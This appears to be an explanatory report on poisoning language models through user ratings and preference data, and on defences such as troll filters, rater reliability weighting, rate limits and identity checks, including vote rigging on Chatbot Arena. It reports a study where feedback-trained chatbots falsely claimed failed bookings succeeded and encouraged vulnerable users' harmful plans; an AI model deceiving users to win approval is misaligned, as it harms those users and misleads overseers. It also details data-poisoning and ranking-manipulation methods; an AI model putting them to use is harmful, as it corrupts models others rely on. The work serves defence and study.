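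Clarke and colleagues propose that a model trained only on the old names links them to the task of naming birds, but that the modern names rule this out, so the model links the old-fashioned style to Michael. A minimum number of bad examples is still needed. With 100 instead of 600, the rate in one of the models was under 8%.

These examples were written answers rather than ratings, so it is unclear whether feedback works the same way. If it does, a developer who tests a suspicious batch of feedback by training a model on that batch alone could wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

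### What users would see

The attack on facts mostly failed when the model answered open-ended questions, which is how people use chatbots; they don't see which of two statements the model assigns a higher probability to. Hilel and colleagues found the invented facts in only 16% of open-ended answers, even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of the 10,000 training examples, and no manipulator could supply half the feedback on a major product. Their conference poster gives lower figures of 11% for invented facts and 8% for false headlines.

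GPT-4o gave each of these answers a score from 0 to 1 for repeating a planted claim and another for subtler signs of influence, such as an unexplained negative tone. The researchers weighted the first score at 0.7 and the second at 0.3, and counted an answer as poisoned if the total reached 0.4. Subtle influence could contribute at most 0.3, so an answer counted only if GPT-4o also found that it at least partly repeated the planted claim.

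A model can assign a false statement a higher probability than a true one and still hardly ever make it. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of answering a question with a particular true sentence, and a one in a million chance of answering with a particular false one. If training raises the second chance to one in 1,000, the false sentence will rank above the true one in every multiple-choice comparison, but 999 out of 1,000 users who ask the question will still get some other answer.

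The attack on code was more successful. The researchers rewarded programs that connected to a financial website without checking the site's identity, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the traffic. The model then wrote this insecure code in 60% of open-ended answers. The attack possibly worked better because the secure and insecure programs are nearly identical. Almost any answer to the request uses one or the other, so a moderate change in the model's preferences shows up immediately, whereas a question about an unknown animal has many possible answers.

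The attack on code may also have needed far more bad ratings. In the first version of the study, 2,000 of the 5,000 examples in the code test came from the attacker. The result should still concern companies that train coding assistants on users' reactions, because an insecure program can work well and satisfy most users.

The training method also made a large difference. When Hilel and colleagues replaced KTO with DPO and kept the model, the data and the proportion of bad ratings the same, the effect was much smaller. In their abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they write that the effects persist under both methods, which is true but leaves out how much weaker they were under DPO. Outsiders often don't know which method a company uses, so they can't tell which result applies to it.

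No one has tested the attack on a commercial product from start to finish. According to the poster, the attacker's prompts got GPT-5 to produce the planted statement 43% of the time, compared with 68% for Zephyr, so the first step works on at least one commercial model. Whether the later steps would work is unknown. A company might filter out strange prompts, ignore ratings from new accounts or balance user feedback against other rewards, and Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that such measures may already stop the attack. They also tested only one small model on a handful of false claims. Their experiments are good evidence that ratings alone can change what a model treats as true, but they give little idea of how often users of a real product would encounter the planted claims.

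### Other training methods

In an earlier study, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) found that dishonest annotators had to mislabel about 5% of the ratings to reliably weaken a model's refusals.

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, the closest thing to a recent replication, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They mislabelled some of the preference data so that harmful answers were marked as better whenever the prompt contained a certain phrase. When they trained the models directly on this data with DPO, mislabelling 2% of the pairs was enough to make the smallest model comply with every harmful test request that contained the phrase. When they instead trained a reward model on the data and used it to train the chatbot, as Meta did, mislabelling even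 5% had no meaningful effect.

Using a reward model probably helps because the chatbot then writes its own answers during training. If it never writes a harmful answer, a corrupted reward model can't reward one. Rando and Tramèr likewise attribute part of the robustness they saw to the attacker's lack of control over the answers.

The protection disappeared when Sanderson and colleagues also corrupted an earlier stage, in which the model learns to refuse from written examples. They replaced 2% of the refusals with harmful answers. Later training on clean ratings almost completely removed the effect, but the attack succeeded when it also included mislabelled ratings. Ordinary users can't normally reach that earlier stage, but a manipulator could influence both stages if a developer uses conversations with users as written examples and also collects their ratings.

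Differences between the tasks may explain why DPO was so vulnerable here and so resistant at MIT. Sanderson and colleagues tested their models on the same kind of request, with the same phrase, as in the mislabelled data. The MIT attacker needed feedback on strange prompts to change how the model answered ordinary questions.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap between the answers models prefer and the answers they write. The researchers corrupted 10% of the preference pairs in DPO training to make models express negative opinions about AI whenever the subject came up. The models learned to assign the negative answer a higher probability than the alternative, but this carried over only partly to the answers they wrote for new prompts. This may be because DPO rewards a model for widening the gap between two answers' probabilities, which it can do without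 making the preferred answer likely.

The damage also depends on whether the attacker can change existing training data or only add to it. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who can only add examples may need very many examples to mislead preference tuning, and an attack that succeeds by reversing a small, well-chosen set of existing labels. Users can add ratings but can't reverse anyone else's, so studies in which the attacker edits the data, including the one by Sanderson and colleagues, probably overstate what a user could do with the same number of ratings.

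### When nobody cheats

User feedback can also damage a model when every rating is sincere. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from users simulated by other language models. They repeated a cycle of conversations, ratings and KTO training until the ratings stopped improving. In one setting, users asked for help with personal problems such as a temptation to take drugs. In another, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the users couldn't see the error.

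When all users gave ratings that a chatbot could exploit, harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. The chatbot claimed that failed bookings had gone through, and it encouraged people to give in to temptation because they gave it a thumbs-up for agreeing with them. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the personal-problems setting exploitable, while the rest gave good ratings only to sound advice. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2% from details of their background and encouraged their harmful plans, but still advised everyone else properly. It scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

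The researchers chose the 2% figure without estimating how many real people rate this way, and the simulated users rated as instructed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some evidence from real users. It examined thumbs ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found that users tended to rate conversations favourably even when the conversations could disempower them, for instance by weakening their own judgement. But the ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.

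The exploitable users in the simulation honestly gave a thumbs-up to answers they liked, so sanctioning their accounts or warning them to rate honestly would not have helped. A developer could discount their ratings, but would first have to identify the gullible users, and would then be taking influence away from the people the chatbot was harming.

Williams and colleagues tried changing the training data instead. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour did little, even when these made up 75% of the data. Having another model remove conversations with harmful answers before training worked better, but not reliably. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of their trips instead.

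## Experiments on discounting suspect feedback

Williams and colleagues filtered conversations by what the chatbot had said, without considering who had rated it. A developer can also look at the rater's past ratings. Ten unusual ratings from one person are stronger evidence of manipulation than one, so the developer might be able to discount a manipulator's feedback without proving that any particular rating was dishonest.

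In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this at Meta with a benchmark called SafetyMix. They trained a small classifier with 128 million parameters to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, such as insults. Simulated users supplied 200 training messages, about ten each, and labelled every message safe or unsafe. Honest users, called helpers, always gave the correct label, and the rest were trolls.

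### Comparing users with a model's predictions

The filters start by splitting the labels into several parts. For each part, they train a classifier on the other parts and use it to predict the labels it hasn't seen. A label is suspect if it contradicts the classifier's prediction.

Ju and colleagues tested several filters. One drops each suspect label. Another drops every label from any user whose labels contradict the predictions too often. A combined filter drops every label from the worst users, then drops the suspect labels from everyone else. They then trained the final classifier on the remaining labels.

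The table gives the final classifier's error rate when half the users were trolls. Mistakes on safe and unsafe messages count equally, so guessing would give 50%. The last column gives the error rate when the researchers used their own knowledge of which labels were wrong.

| Type of troll | No filter | Drop labels | Drop users | Drop both | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: gives the wrong label 80% of the time | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
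| Master: does the same with messages that are hard to judge | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Safe: marks everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe: marks everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Lazy: labels at random 80% of the time | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Gaslight: submits only hard unsafe messages and marks them safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |
| No trolls | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |

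Ordinary trolls raised the error from 4% to 31%, and the combined filter brought it down to 12%. Even with perfect knowledge of which labels were wrong, the error was still 8%, because removing those labels left less data to learn from. Dropping all of a user's labels worked less well than dropping individual labels, because ordinary trolls are right a fifth of the time and their correct labels were lost too.

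A softer filter scores each label by combining the model's estimate that the label is correct with the average score of the user's other labels. Suppose the model gives a message a 90% chance of being unsafe and a user marks it safe. The label gets a score of 0.1. If the user's other labels average 0.8 and the two scores count equally, the combined score is 0.45. For a user whose other labels average 0.3, it is 0.2. The filter drops labels below a chosen threshold, so it might keep the first user's label and drop the second's. Using this filter gave an error of 15% against ordinary trolls.

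All of these filters depend on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones. In the test with ordinary trolls, about 40% of the labels were wrong, so the classifier still learned more correct information than incorrect. When half the labels were wrong, an unfiltered classifier did no better than guessing, so comparing users' labels with its predictions would not have shown which users were unreliable.

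### Lies that nobody contradicts

None of the six filters that Ju and colleagues tried worked against gaslight trolls. Five increased the error compared with using no filter, and the sixth, which blends each label with the model's own prediction during training, made no difference.

The likely reason is that the helpers in this test submitted only easy messages. Everything the classifier learned about hard unsafe messages came from the trolls, so its labels tended to match theirs. The filter that drops single labels removed only 12% of the wrong labels, and 71% of the labels it dropped were correct. Dropping whole users removed 63% of the wrong labels and no correct ones, yet it produced the highest error in the table, which Ju and colleagues don't explain.

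In the MIT experiments, no honest user contradicted the attacker's false ratings about wags. Gaslight trolls are much like that attacker, so filters of this kind are likely to fail on the same obscure subjects where dilution fails.

### What a precision of 54% means

Against ordinary trolls, the combined filter had a precision of 54% (the share of flagged items that were bad) and a recall of 83% (the share of bad items that were flagged). Ju and colleagues give these figures for "troll examples" without defining the term. Their perfect-knowledge test relied on knowing which messages had wrong labels, so a troll example is probably a wrong label rather than anything a troll submitted.

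On that reading, we can roughly estimate how many honest users' labels the filter discarded. Trolls gave about 100 of the 200 labels, and about 80 of those were wrong. The filter caught 66 of the 80. Its precision was 54%, compared with 40% for flagging labels at random, so it must have flagged about 123 labels, 57 of which were correct. Trolls gave only about 20 correct labels, so the filter discarded at least 37 of the helpers' 100 labels.

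This may still be good enough for discounting feedback. The filter removed 57 correct labels and 66 wrong ones, and the final classifier's error fell from 31% to 12%. Helpers lost only some influence over the model. When there were no trolls, the filter raised the error by only one percentage point.

Against ordinary trolls, dropping whole users had the highest precision of any filter, at 67%, but left the error at 23%. A filter that produces a good model may therefore be bad at identifying trolls. Even 67% precision is nowhere near good enough for a warning or a ban. Those penalties apply to people rather than single labels, and Ju and colleagues don't report how many helpers lost all their labels.

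Precision would probably be even lower on a real product, because far fewer than 40% of the ratings would be dishonest. In the experiment, the filter flagged nearly half of all correct labels. At that rate, if only 1% of labels were wrong, fewer than 2% of its flags would be right. Cleaner data should improve the predictions and reduce false alarms, so the true figure would be higher. But to match the experiment's 54% precision with the same recall, the filter could flag no more than about one correct label in 140.

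### Ratings from a live chatbot

Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, to adults in the United States in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that users could give each message a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and could choose a reason for a thumbs-down, such as "off topic", "nonsensical" or "rude". Meta planned to filter the data by user, then retrain the model in large batches instead of updating it as feedback arrived.

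Ju and colleagues checked their approach on early conversations with BlenderBot 3. Paid workers judged 31% of users' messages to be poor, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. The researchers then tested whether an existing safety classifier could pick out the poor messages in a sample of 527. It did better when each message's score also took account of the same person's other messages, which suggests that people who misbehave tend to do it repeatedly. This is little evidence about dishonest feedback, because the check didn't involve any ratings and someone can insult a chatbot and still rate it honestly.

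In a later study using real ratings, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to BlenderBot 3. They tested it on messages that three paid workers had judged unanimously, and the reward model was right 80.7% of the time. When the researchers dropped feedback from users who disagreed too often with a model's predictions, accuracy rose to 82.0%. A reward model trained on 22,928 judgements from paid workers reached 88.8%, though the test favoured it because paid workers had also set the right answers.

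The filter therefore helped much less than in the simulations. There may have been fewer trolls to catch. The filter also had less data on each user. Only 19% of conversations contained any thumbs reactions, averaging two or three in each of those conversations, whereas each SafetyMix user gave about ten labels. Unless users came back often, their records were too short to tell a troll from someone with an unusual opinion.

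Xu and colleagues also looked at whether hostile users rated dishonestly. They classed about a quarter of the conversations as adversarial because software had flagged more than 5% of the messages in them as unsafe. Paid workers agreed with 91.7% of the thumbs-up ratings in ordinary conversations, but with only 80.9% in adversarial ones. That was only slightly higher than the 76.6% of unrated answers in adversarial conversations that the workers judged to be good, so a hostile user's thumbs-up was less informative. But Xu and colleagues suggest that much of the feedback from hostile users was genuine, so a developer who ignored all of it would lose many honest ratings.

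### Learning from consistent liars

If a rater is reliably wrong, a developer can learn from them by believing the opposite. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) tests this with a method borrowed from automated essay marking, where some human markers are stricter than others. Several users label each message. A statistical model then uses only these labels, not the text of the messages, to sort the messages into two groups and estimate how often each user labels messages in each group "safe".

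Suppose Ann and Ben always agree and Carl always says the opposite. We can tell from the labels that there are two kinds of message, but not whether Carl is lying or Ann and Ben are. Ilagan assumes that the larger group of messages is the safe one, on the grounds that any decent chatbot gives safe answers more than half the time. The method therefore relies on the chatbot being mostly safe rather than on most users being honest.

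In Ilagan's simulations, 50 users labelled 200 messages, with five labels for each message. Some trolls were "diligent" and deliberately gave the wrong label, while others were lazy and chose at random. When 90% of the users were diligent trolls who lied 95% of the time, the method recovered the correct labels with high accuracy and always did better than a majority vote. When 90% were lazy trolls who guessed 95% of the time, the method was highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a majority vote. Random labels contain no information, whereas a reversed label contains as much as a correct one. With 90% trolls, only five users were not trolls, so more than half the messages would have had no label from any of them.

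The method would be hard to apply to a real product. Usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer, so the developer would have to show it to strangers, which raises privacy problems. Each simulated user also labelled about 20 messages, far more than most people would label voluntarily. A seller who lied only about headphones would look like a helper, unlike the diligent trolls, who lied about everything. A seller who found out that the developer was reversing their ratings could also give their own product a thumbs-down.

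A more recent method doesn't need several people to rate the same thing. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, train a reward model and, at the same time, learn a trust value t for each rater. They assume that the probability of a rater preferring one option to another is

σ(t × [score of the first − score of the second])

where σ is the same squeezing function as before. If t is positive, the method believes the rater. If t is close to zero it ignores them, and if t is negative it believes the opposite of what they say.

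Reversing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves these probabilities unchanged. The ratings alone therefore fit two opposite accounts of who is lying, just as with Ann, Ben and Carl. Hosseini and colleagues' method chooses between them correctly only when most raters are reliable. In simulations that met this condition, it chose correctly about 99% of the time. The researchers also tested it on four simulated control tasks of the kind used to train robots, but not on a language model.

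### Do newer methods replace these experiments?

Since SafetyMix, researchers have built similar ideas into preference tuning for much larger models. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, weight each comparison by the probability that the rater got it right. Let p be the probability, according to the model in training, that the answer the rater chose really is the better one, and let h be the rater's estimated reliability. The probability that the label is correct is then

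w = ph / [ph + (1 − p)(1 − h)]

Suppose the model gives the rater's choice a 20% chance of being better. If the rater's reliability is 0.9, w is 0.69 and the model mostly learns from the label as given. If it is 0.6, w is 0.27 and the model mostly learns the opposite. The method then moves each rater's reliability towards the average w of their labels, so people who often disagree with the model gradually lose influence.

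Cao and colleagues tried this on comparisons from 227 human raters. Another language model judged an 8-billion-parameter model's answers better than a set of reference answers 39.3% of the time after ordinary DPO and 44.4% with the new weights.

The method still has a problem with subjects the model has no information about. If wags are such a subject, p is about 0.5 and w is the rater's reliability, so the model would accept feedback from a manipulator with a good record. As the model came to accept the false claim, p would rise and so would its trust in the manipulator. Cao and colleagues warn that the method might trust the wrong labels if the starting model were badly misaligned.

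Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate raters' reliability from how much their labels agree, without using the language model's judgments. They then give more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree, so a 5–0 vote counts for more than a 3–2 vote. On a benchmark of difficult questions, this raised one model's win rate from 43.7% to 46.6%.

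Neither team tested its method on people who were trying to manipulate the model. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* says that earlier work on robust preference tuning mainly deals with random errors or shifts in the data. Its own defence is built for deliberate attacks. It removes the K comparisons that could do the most harm if someone had reversed them, whether or not anyone did, and it doesn't judge raters. In the simple models the paper studies, this potential harm depends only on how much the two answers differ, so the developer can calculate it before training.

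The researchers reversed 30% of the labels in a set of 160,000 comparisons. When they chose the labels whose reversal would do the most harm, the defence cut the distance between the resulting model and one trained on clean data from 0.155 to 0.018, where 0 means no difference. Against an attack that steered the model towards a chosen result, the defence worked only when combined with a penalty for moving far from the starting model, and it reduced the distance by just 9.3% compared with that penalty alone. When the attacker reversed a smaller share of labels, the defence could do more harm than the attack, because it also removes good data. Few manipulators could supply close to 30% of the feedback on a popular product, so a developer who used the defence might discard good data and gain very little protection.

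| Study | What the researchers trained | Source of bad feedback | Uses raters' records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ju and colleagues | Small safety classifier | Simulated trolls | Yes |
| Ilagan | Small safety classifier | Simulated trolls | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | Reward model for a chatbot | Real users with unknown motives | Yes |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Simulated control systems | Simulated liars | Yes |
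| Cao and colleagues | Language models with 7–8 billion parameters | Paid raters' errors, and added noise | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues | Language models with 7–8 billion parameters | Disagreement among raters | Yes |
| *Robust Direct Preference Optimization* | Mainly simple models using text features | Deliberately reversed labels | No |

The newer work shows that weighting raters by reliability is practical in a full language model and can improve the model. It doesn't replace SafetyMix as evidence about manipulation, because none of these studies uses raters' records to catch deliberate liars while training a full language model.

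### What honest minorities lose

Most of these methods treat disagreement as a sign of unreliability, but people also disagree because they want different things. Suppose a tenth of users like blunt answers and everyone else likes gentle ones. A model trained on all their ratings will predict that people prefer gentle answers. Someone who likes bluntness rates ten pairs of answers, six of which differ mainly in tone, and contradicts the prediction on those six. If the filter drops users who disagree more than half the time, it drops all ten ratings, including the four about factual accuracy.

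Huang and colleagues' method drops a comparison as a tie if the raters show no clear preference. With a simple vote count, about 12% of the comparisons in each of their two datasets were ties. With reliability estimates, 29% were ties in one dataset and 32% in the other. Huang and colleagues regard dropping these comparisons as removing noise, and some of them surely are noise. But people may honestly disagree about others, and a model trained without those learns nothing about what either side wants.

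Discounting suspect feedback may also disadvantage new users. In the dataset that identified its raters, most of those with the lowest reliability scores had labelled very few examples, so the method couldn't estimate their reliability properly. On a public product, a large share of users have given similarly little feedback.

None of these studies measured what minorities lose when suspect feedback is discounted. The usual benchmarks can't show it, because they rely on one judge with one set of tastes. The BlenderBot 3 data show how often honest users are likely to fail a test of whether they agree with others. Paid workers rated as good 38% of the answers that users had marked as off topic and 53% of those marked as nonsensical. Cao and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of the comparisons in modern preference datasets may be wrong or inconsistent. If manipulators are rare, most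 of the people a filter flags will be honest users who are careless or have unusual opinions.

Filters that rely on a model's predictions are also most likely to reject feedback when the model is wrong and the user is right, which is when the feedback is most useful. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked two models to revise answers that real users had complained about. The larger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without seeing the complaint and in 89% after seeing it. For the smaller model, the rate rose from 26% to 53%.

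The researchers then took the cases where only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model to judge which revision was better. It chose the corrected answer only 34% of the time for the larger model's revisions and 54% of the time for the smaller one's. These figures are rough, because the automatic check on whether a problem had been fixed often disagreed with a human annotator. The check was much more reliable in a test with errors that the researchers had planted, where the judge chose the corrected answer 55% of the time for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one. The study was about revising answers, not training on them, but a filter that relied on a model's judgment would have the same problem, and would count a correction against the user who made it if the model didn't recognise it as an improvement.

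A developer can reduce these losses by having people review a sample of the rejected feedback and checking whether the filter rejects feedback from users in some countries or languages more often than others. It can also avoid setting the threshold by benchmark scores alone.

### Confining feedback to one account

A developer could keep suspect feedback out of the shared model without discarding it, by letting it affect only the answers that the same user gets. For example, the product could store a note that this user likes blunt answers and include it with each of their requests, without changing the model's weights.

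Don-Yehiya and colleagues make a similar distinction for honest feedback, saying that subjective complaints, like that of the user who wanted a vegan pasta recipe, may be useful for personalisation but shouldn't guide general training. If a developer used suspect ratings only for personalisation, an honest user flagged by mistake would still get the answers they like. A seller who rewarded praise for their own headphones would see more of it in their own answers, but that wouldn't earn them anything. Because a mistake harms the user so little, a developer could reasonably do this on weak evidence, such as a flag from a filter with a precision of 54%.

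Restricting the effect of a user's ratings to their own account would also make it harder for manipulators to test whether they had succeeded. A manipulator who looked at their own account would think the ratings had worked, and would need a second account to find out that nobody else's answers had changed. If the developer doesn't tell users about the restriction, though, this is silent discounting and has the same ethical problems.

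Some feedback shouldn't affect even the user's own answers. Users shouldn't be able to switch off a chatbot's refusals on their own account by rewarding it for giving dangerous instructions. Personal settings could also harm the user they are meant to please, just as the chatbot harmed exploitable users in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

None of these experiments compared confining feedback with discounting it, so the benefits of confining it are still a matter of argument. The main drawback would be that other people miss corrections they need. If a flagged user points out that the chatbot gives the wrong dose for a medicine, storing the correction as a personal preference would leave everyone else with the error. A developer could check factual corrections separately and use those that turn out to be right, whoever sent them.

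## Rate limits and identity checks on a public voting site

Besides filtering feedback after it arrives, a developer can limit how much one person sends by capping submissions from each account and checking who opens accounts. The best-documented example of these defences is Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a public website that ranks AI models by visitors' votes. Researchers have attacked offline copies of the site and estimated how much its defences would cost an attacker.

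### How votes become rankings

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, and two randomly chosen models answer it. The visitor votes for the better answer before the site reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear don't count towards the rankings.

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which is also common in preference tuning. On a scale borrowed from chess, a model with score a beats a model with score b with probability

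1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

so a model with a lead of 100 points should win 64% of the time. The site looks for the scores that make its recorded votes most likely, and ranks the models by them. A model's score therefore depends on how strong its opponents are, which depends in turn on how they did against everyone else.

### Two attacks on offline copies

Because the site hides the models' names, someone who wants to promote one model has to recognise its answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that simple software can do this. They trained it to identify models by the words they use, and it was right more than 95% of the time with well-chosen prompts. They told the site about the weakness in August 2024, and some of the site's developers became co-authors.

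The team then simulated an attacker on a copy of 1.67 million past votes from 477,322 users. The attacker voted for or against the target model whenever it recognised that model, and otherwise didn't vote. Lifting the second-ranked model to first place took 696 votes, and lifting the fifth-ranked model there took 3,127. The lowest-ranked model climbed four places with only 381 votes, partly because it had fewer honest votes to outweigh.

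These vote counts understate the effort the attack takes, because the target appears in few of the random pairings. The attacker had to send 45,000 prompts to cast the 696 votes and 206,000 to cast the 3,127.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way for an attacker to use almost every pairing to raise a target model's rank. If the model ranked just above the target loses a vote to a third model, its score falls slightly, and the target may overtake it without being in that pairing. On a copy of Chatbot Arena with about 1.7 million votes and 129 models, 20,000 votes cast this way raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on the target's own pairings.

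Min and colleagues say that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a model's rank. Huang, Nasr and colleagues had earlier put the figure at roughly a thousand, but the reduction is bigger than it seems. Min and colleagues count every pairing the attacker sees as a vote, and by that count the earlier attack needed at least 10,000 votes to move a model one place.

But most of Min and colleagues' experiments used 20,000 votes, and in many of them the attacker knew which model wrote each answer. The main target models also ranked low, at around 92nd place, where a small change in score can move a model past several others. In a more realistic test with 25 models, the attacker had to identify the models from their answers. The attack then raised the target model by five places on average with access to the full voting history, and by three with only the public scores.

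Honest votes did little to cancel the attack, as in the MIT experiments on training. When other users cast 100,000 votes at the same time, the target's gain shrank by only about one place.

### What each defence costs

Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack as

⌈N/m⌉ × (cost of an account) + N × (cost of an action) + (cost of the recognition software)

where N is the number of actions the attacker needs, m is the number each account may take, and the brackets mean rounding up. An action can be a vote or just a prompt. With no defences, one account is enough and actions are nearly free, so the attacker pays only for the software, which cost the team at most $440 to build. The site has always had some defences, so this was never the real price.

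**Bot protection** is meant to block automated visitors. The site already used a service from Cloudflare, an internet security company, before it worked with the researchers. An attacker has to disguise a script as a person or pay people to vote, which raises the cost of each action, though Huang, Nasr and colleagues don't estimate by how much. Honest visitors aren't affected unless the service mistakes them for bots, in which case they may be unable to vote.

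**Rate limits** reduce m, and their effect depends heavily on whether they count votes or prompts. An attacker who needs 3,127 votes would need 626 accounts if each could cast five votes, but 41,200 if each could send only five prompts, whether or not a vote followed. Counting prompts gives much less extra protection against Min and colleagues' attack, because nearly every prompt leads to a useful vote. At five votes per account, their 20,000 votes would take 4,000 accounts.

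Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest setting the cap within the range of normal use, such as at the median user's level. A cap at the median can restrict up to half of honest users. The average user in their data voted only 3.5 times, but a few frequent voters can raise an average. Suppose nine users vote twice each and a tenth user votes 17 times, which also averages 3.5. A cap of five would affect only the tenth user, but it would remove 12 of the 35 votes. Some sites cap votes per internet address instead of per account, so everyone in a university or office may have to share one allowance.

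**Log-in** makes extra accounts more expensive for an attacker, who needs a separate email address, social media profile or phone number for each. Honest users usually have one already, so they spend little money, but they lose time and anonymity. Huang, Nasr and colleagues warn that people may also use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous, which would change what the rankings measure. LMArena, as the site called itself for a while, said its votes come from "intrinsic motivation", and visitors who are merely curious may not bother to register just to cast three or four unpaid votes.

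CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from software, make every action take time or money. Commercial services solve them automatically for a fee. If a service charged a fifth of a cent per puzzle, an attacker who sent 206,000 prompts would pay $412. If each puzzle took an honest voter ten seconds, voters would have spent about 4,600 hours on puzzles for the 1.67 million votes in the data. Showing puzzles only to suspicious visitors would save most of that time.

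**Rejecting repeated prompts** raises the attacker's costs. Huang, Nasr and colleagues' software had to learn how each model answers a particular prompt, at a cost of about $2.20 per prompt. The attacker would pay about $6,900 if each of the 3,127 votes needed a new prompt, or about $453,000 if all 206,000 prompts had to be new. But Min and colleagues' software also worked on prompts it hadn't seen before, so the cost may be far lower. Honest visitors who ask common questions would also lose their votes.

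### Finding odd voters

The site can also look for users with unusual voting patterns. A test by Huang, Nasr and colleagues calculates how likely an honest voter would be to make a user's choices, then compares the result with those of simulated honest voters. It flags the user if fewer than 1% of the simulated voters made choices at least as unlikely.

Suppose a user sees five pairings, and in each one honest voters choose the stronger model 80% of the time. Only 0.7% of honest voters would choose the weaker model four or more times, so the test would flag a user who did. About 6% would choose it at least three times, so a user who chose it exactly three times would pass.

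The 1% threshold also means the test would flag about 4,800 of the 477,322 users in the data if all of them were honest. The number of false positives could be higher, because honest users with unusual tastes are more likely to fail this test too.

In simulations, the test caught attackers who voted at random when the target was absent, but failed against those who followed the public ranking in those pairings. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest publishing a slightly wrong ranking to expose attackers who copy it. More distortion makes attackers easier to catch but gives honest readers a less accurate ranking, which is a serious drawback for a site whose purpose is to rank models.

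Min and colleagues also found that an attacker who cast about a fifth of their votes normally reduced the detection rate to 20% and lost less than 15% of the gain in rank. A simpler rule suspended users who gave the same response 100 times in a row. It removed 80% of the gain from one crude attack, but an attacker can avoid it by varying the responses.

They also tried discarding individual votes that contradicted the expected result. The strictest setting dropped a vote for the weaker model whenever the stronger one had more than a 70% chance of winning, which corresponds to a lead of about 147 points. The attacks still gained six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under the loosest setting. The filter also distorts honest results. If a model should win 75% of the time, a quarter of honest voters will prefer its opponent, and the filter discards all their votes, so the stronger model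 appears to win every time.

Rate limits make accounts with unusual voting patterns harder to find. An account limited to five votes leaves little evidence, and most of its votes can be normal. A site with a low cap therefore needs to look for links between accounts, such as similar timing or shared payment details, as well as judging each account separately.

### The price of 200 ratings

The same arithmetic applies to a developer who trains on ratings. Suppose an attacker needs 200 counted ratings, as many as the MIT attacker used. If the developer counts at most five per account, the attacker needs 200 / 5 = 40 accounts.

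The price of those accounts depends on what the site requires to open one. Huang, Nasr and colleagues don't give prices for accounts, so the figures below are assumptions: $0.10 for an account that needs only an email address, $1 for one that needs a phone number, and $50 for one that needs somebody's identity document. The last column is for a developer who also detects 90% of the fake accounts and discards their ratings, so the attacker needs 400 accounts to end up with 40 that count.

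| Check at sign-up | Assumed price per account | 40 accounts | 400 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | $0.10 | $4 | $40 |
| Phone number | $1 | $40 | $400 |
| Identity document | $50 | $2,000 | $20,000 |

A cap on votes per account does almost nothing if accounts cost ten cents each, even when the developer catches nine out of ten fakes. Better detection and higher account prices each make the other more effective, so a developer gains most by raising both. The identity check also has to reject documents that have already been used, or one document could open many accounts.

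The length of the period matters too. If the cap is five ratings a week and the attacker can wait ten weeks, four accounts are enough, at a cost of $200 with identity checks and no detection. A lifetime cap would prevent this, but it would also stop honest users from rating again after their fifth rating. A developer could instead let an account's allowance grow as it builds up a good record, as Resnick and Sami's influence limiter does.

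Whether $2,000 deters an attacker depends on what they stand to gain. It would put off most pranksters, but a seller might recover it from a few dozen sales. Leaderboards can also attract gamblers. Mousterou (2025) noted that Polymarket, a betting site, was using the Chatbot Arena ranking for bets on which company would have the top model at the end of January. Huang, Nasr and colleagues accept that a site can't fully stop an attacker with enough money, who could hire many people to vote.

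### Groups with thousands of accounts

Some groups already have far more accounts than any of these attacks would need. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its model Claude. The accounts had over 16 million exchanges with Claude, or nearly 700 each on average. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

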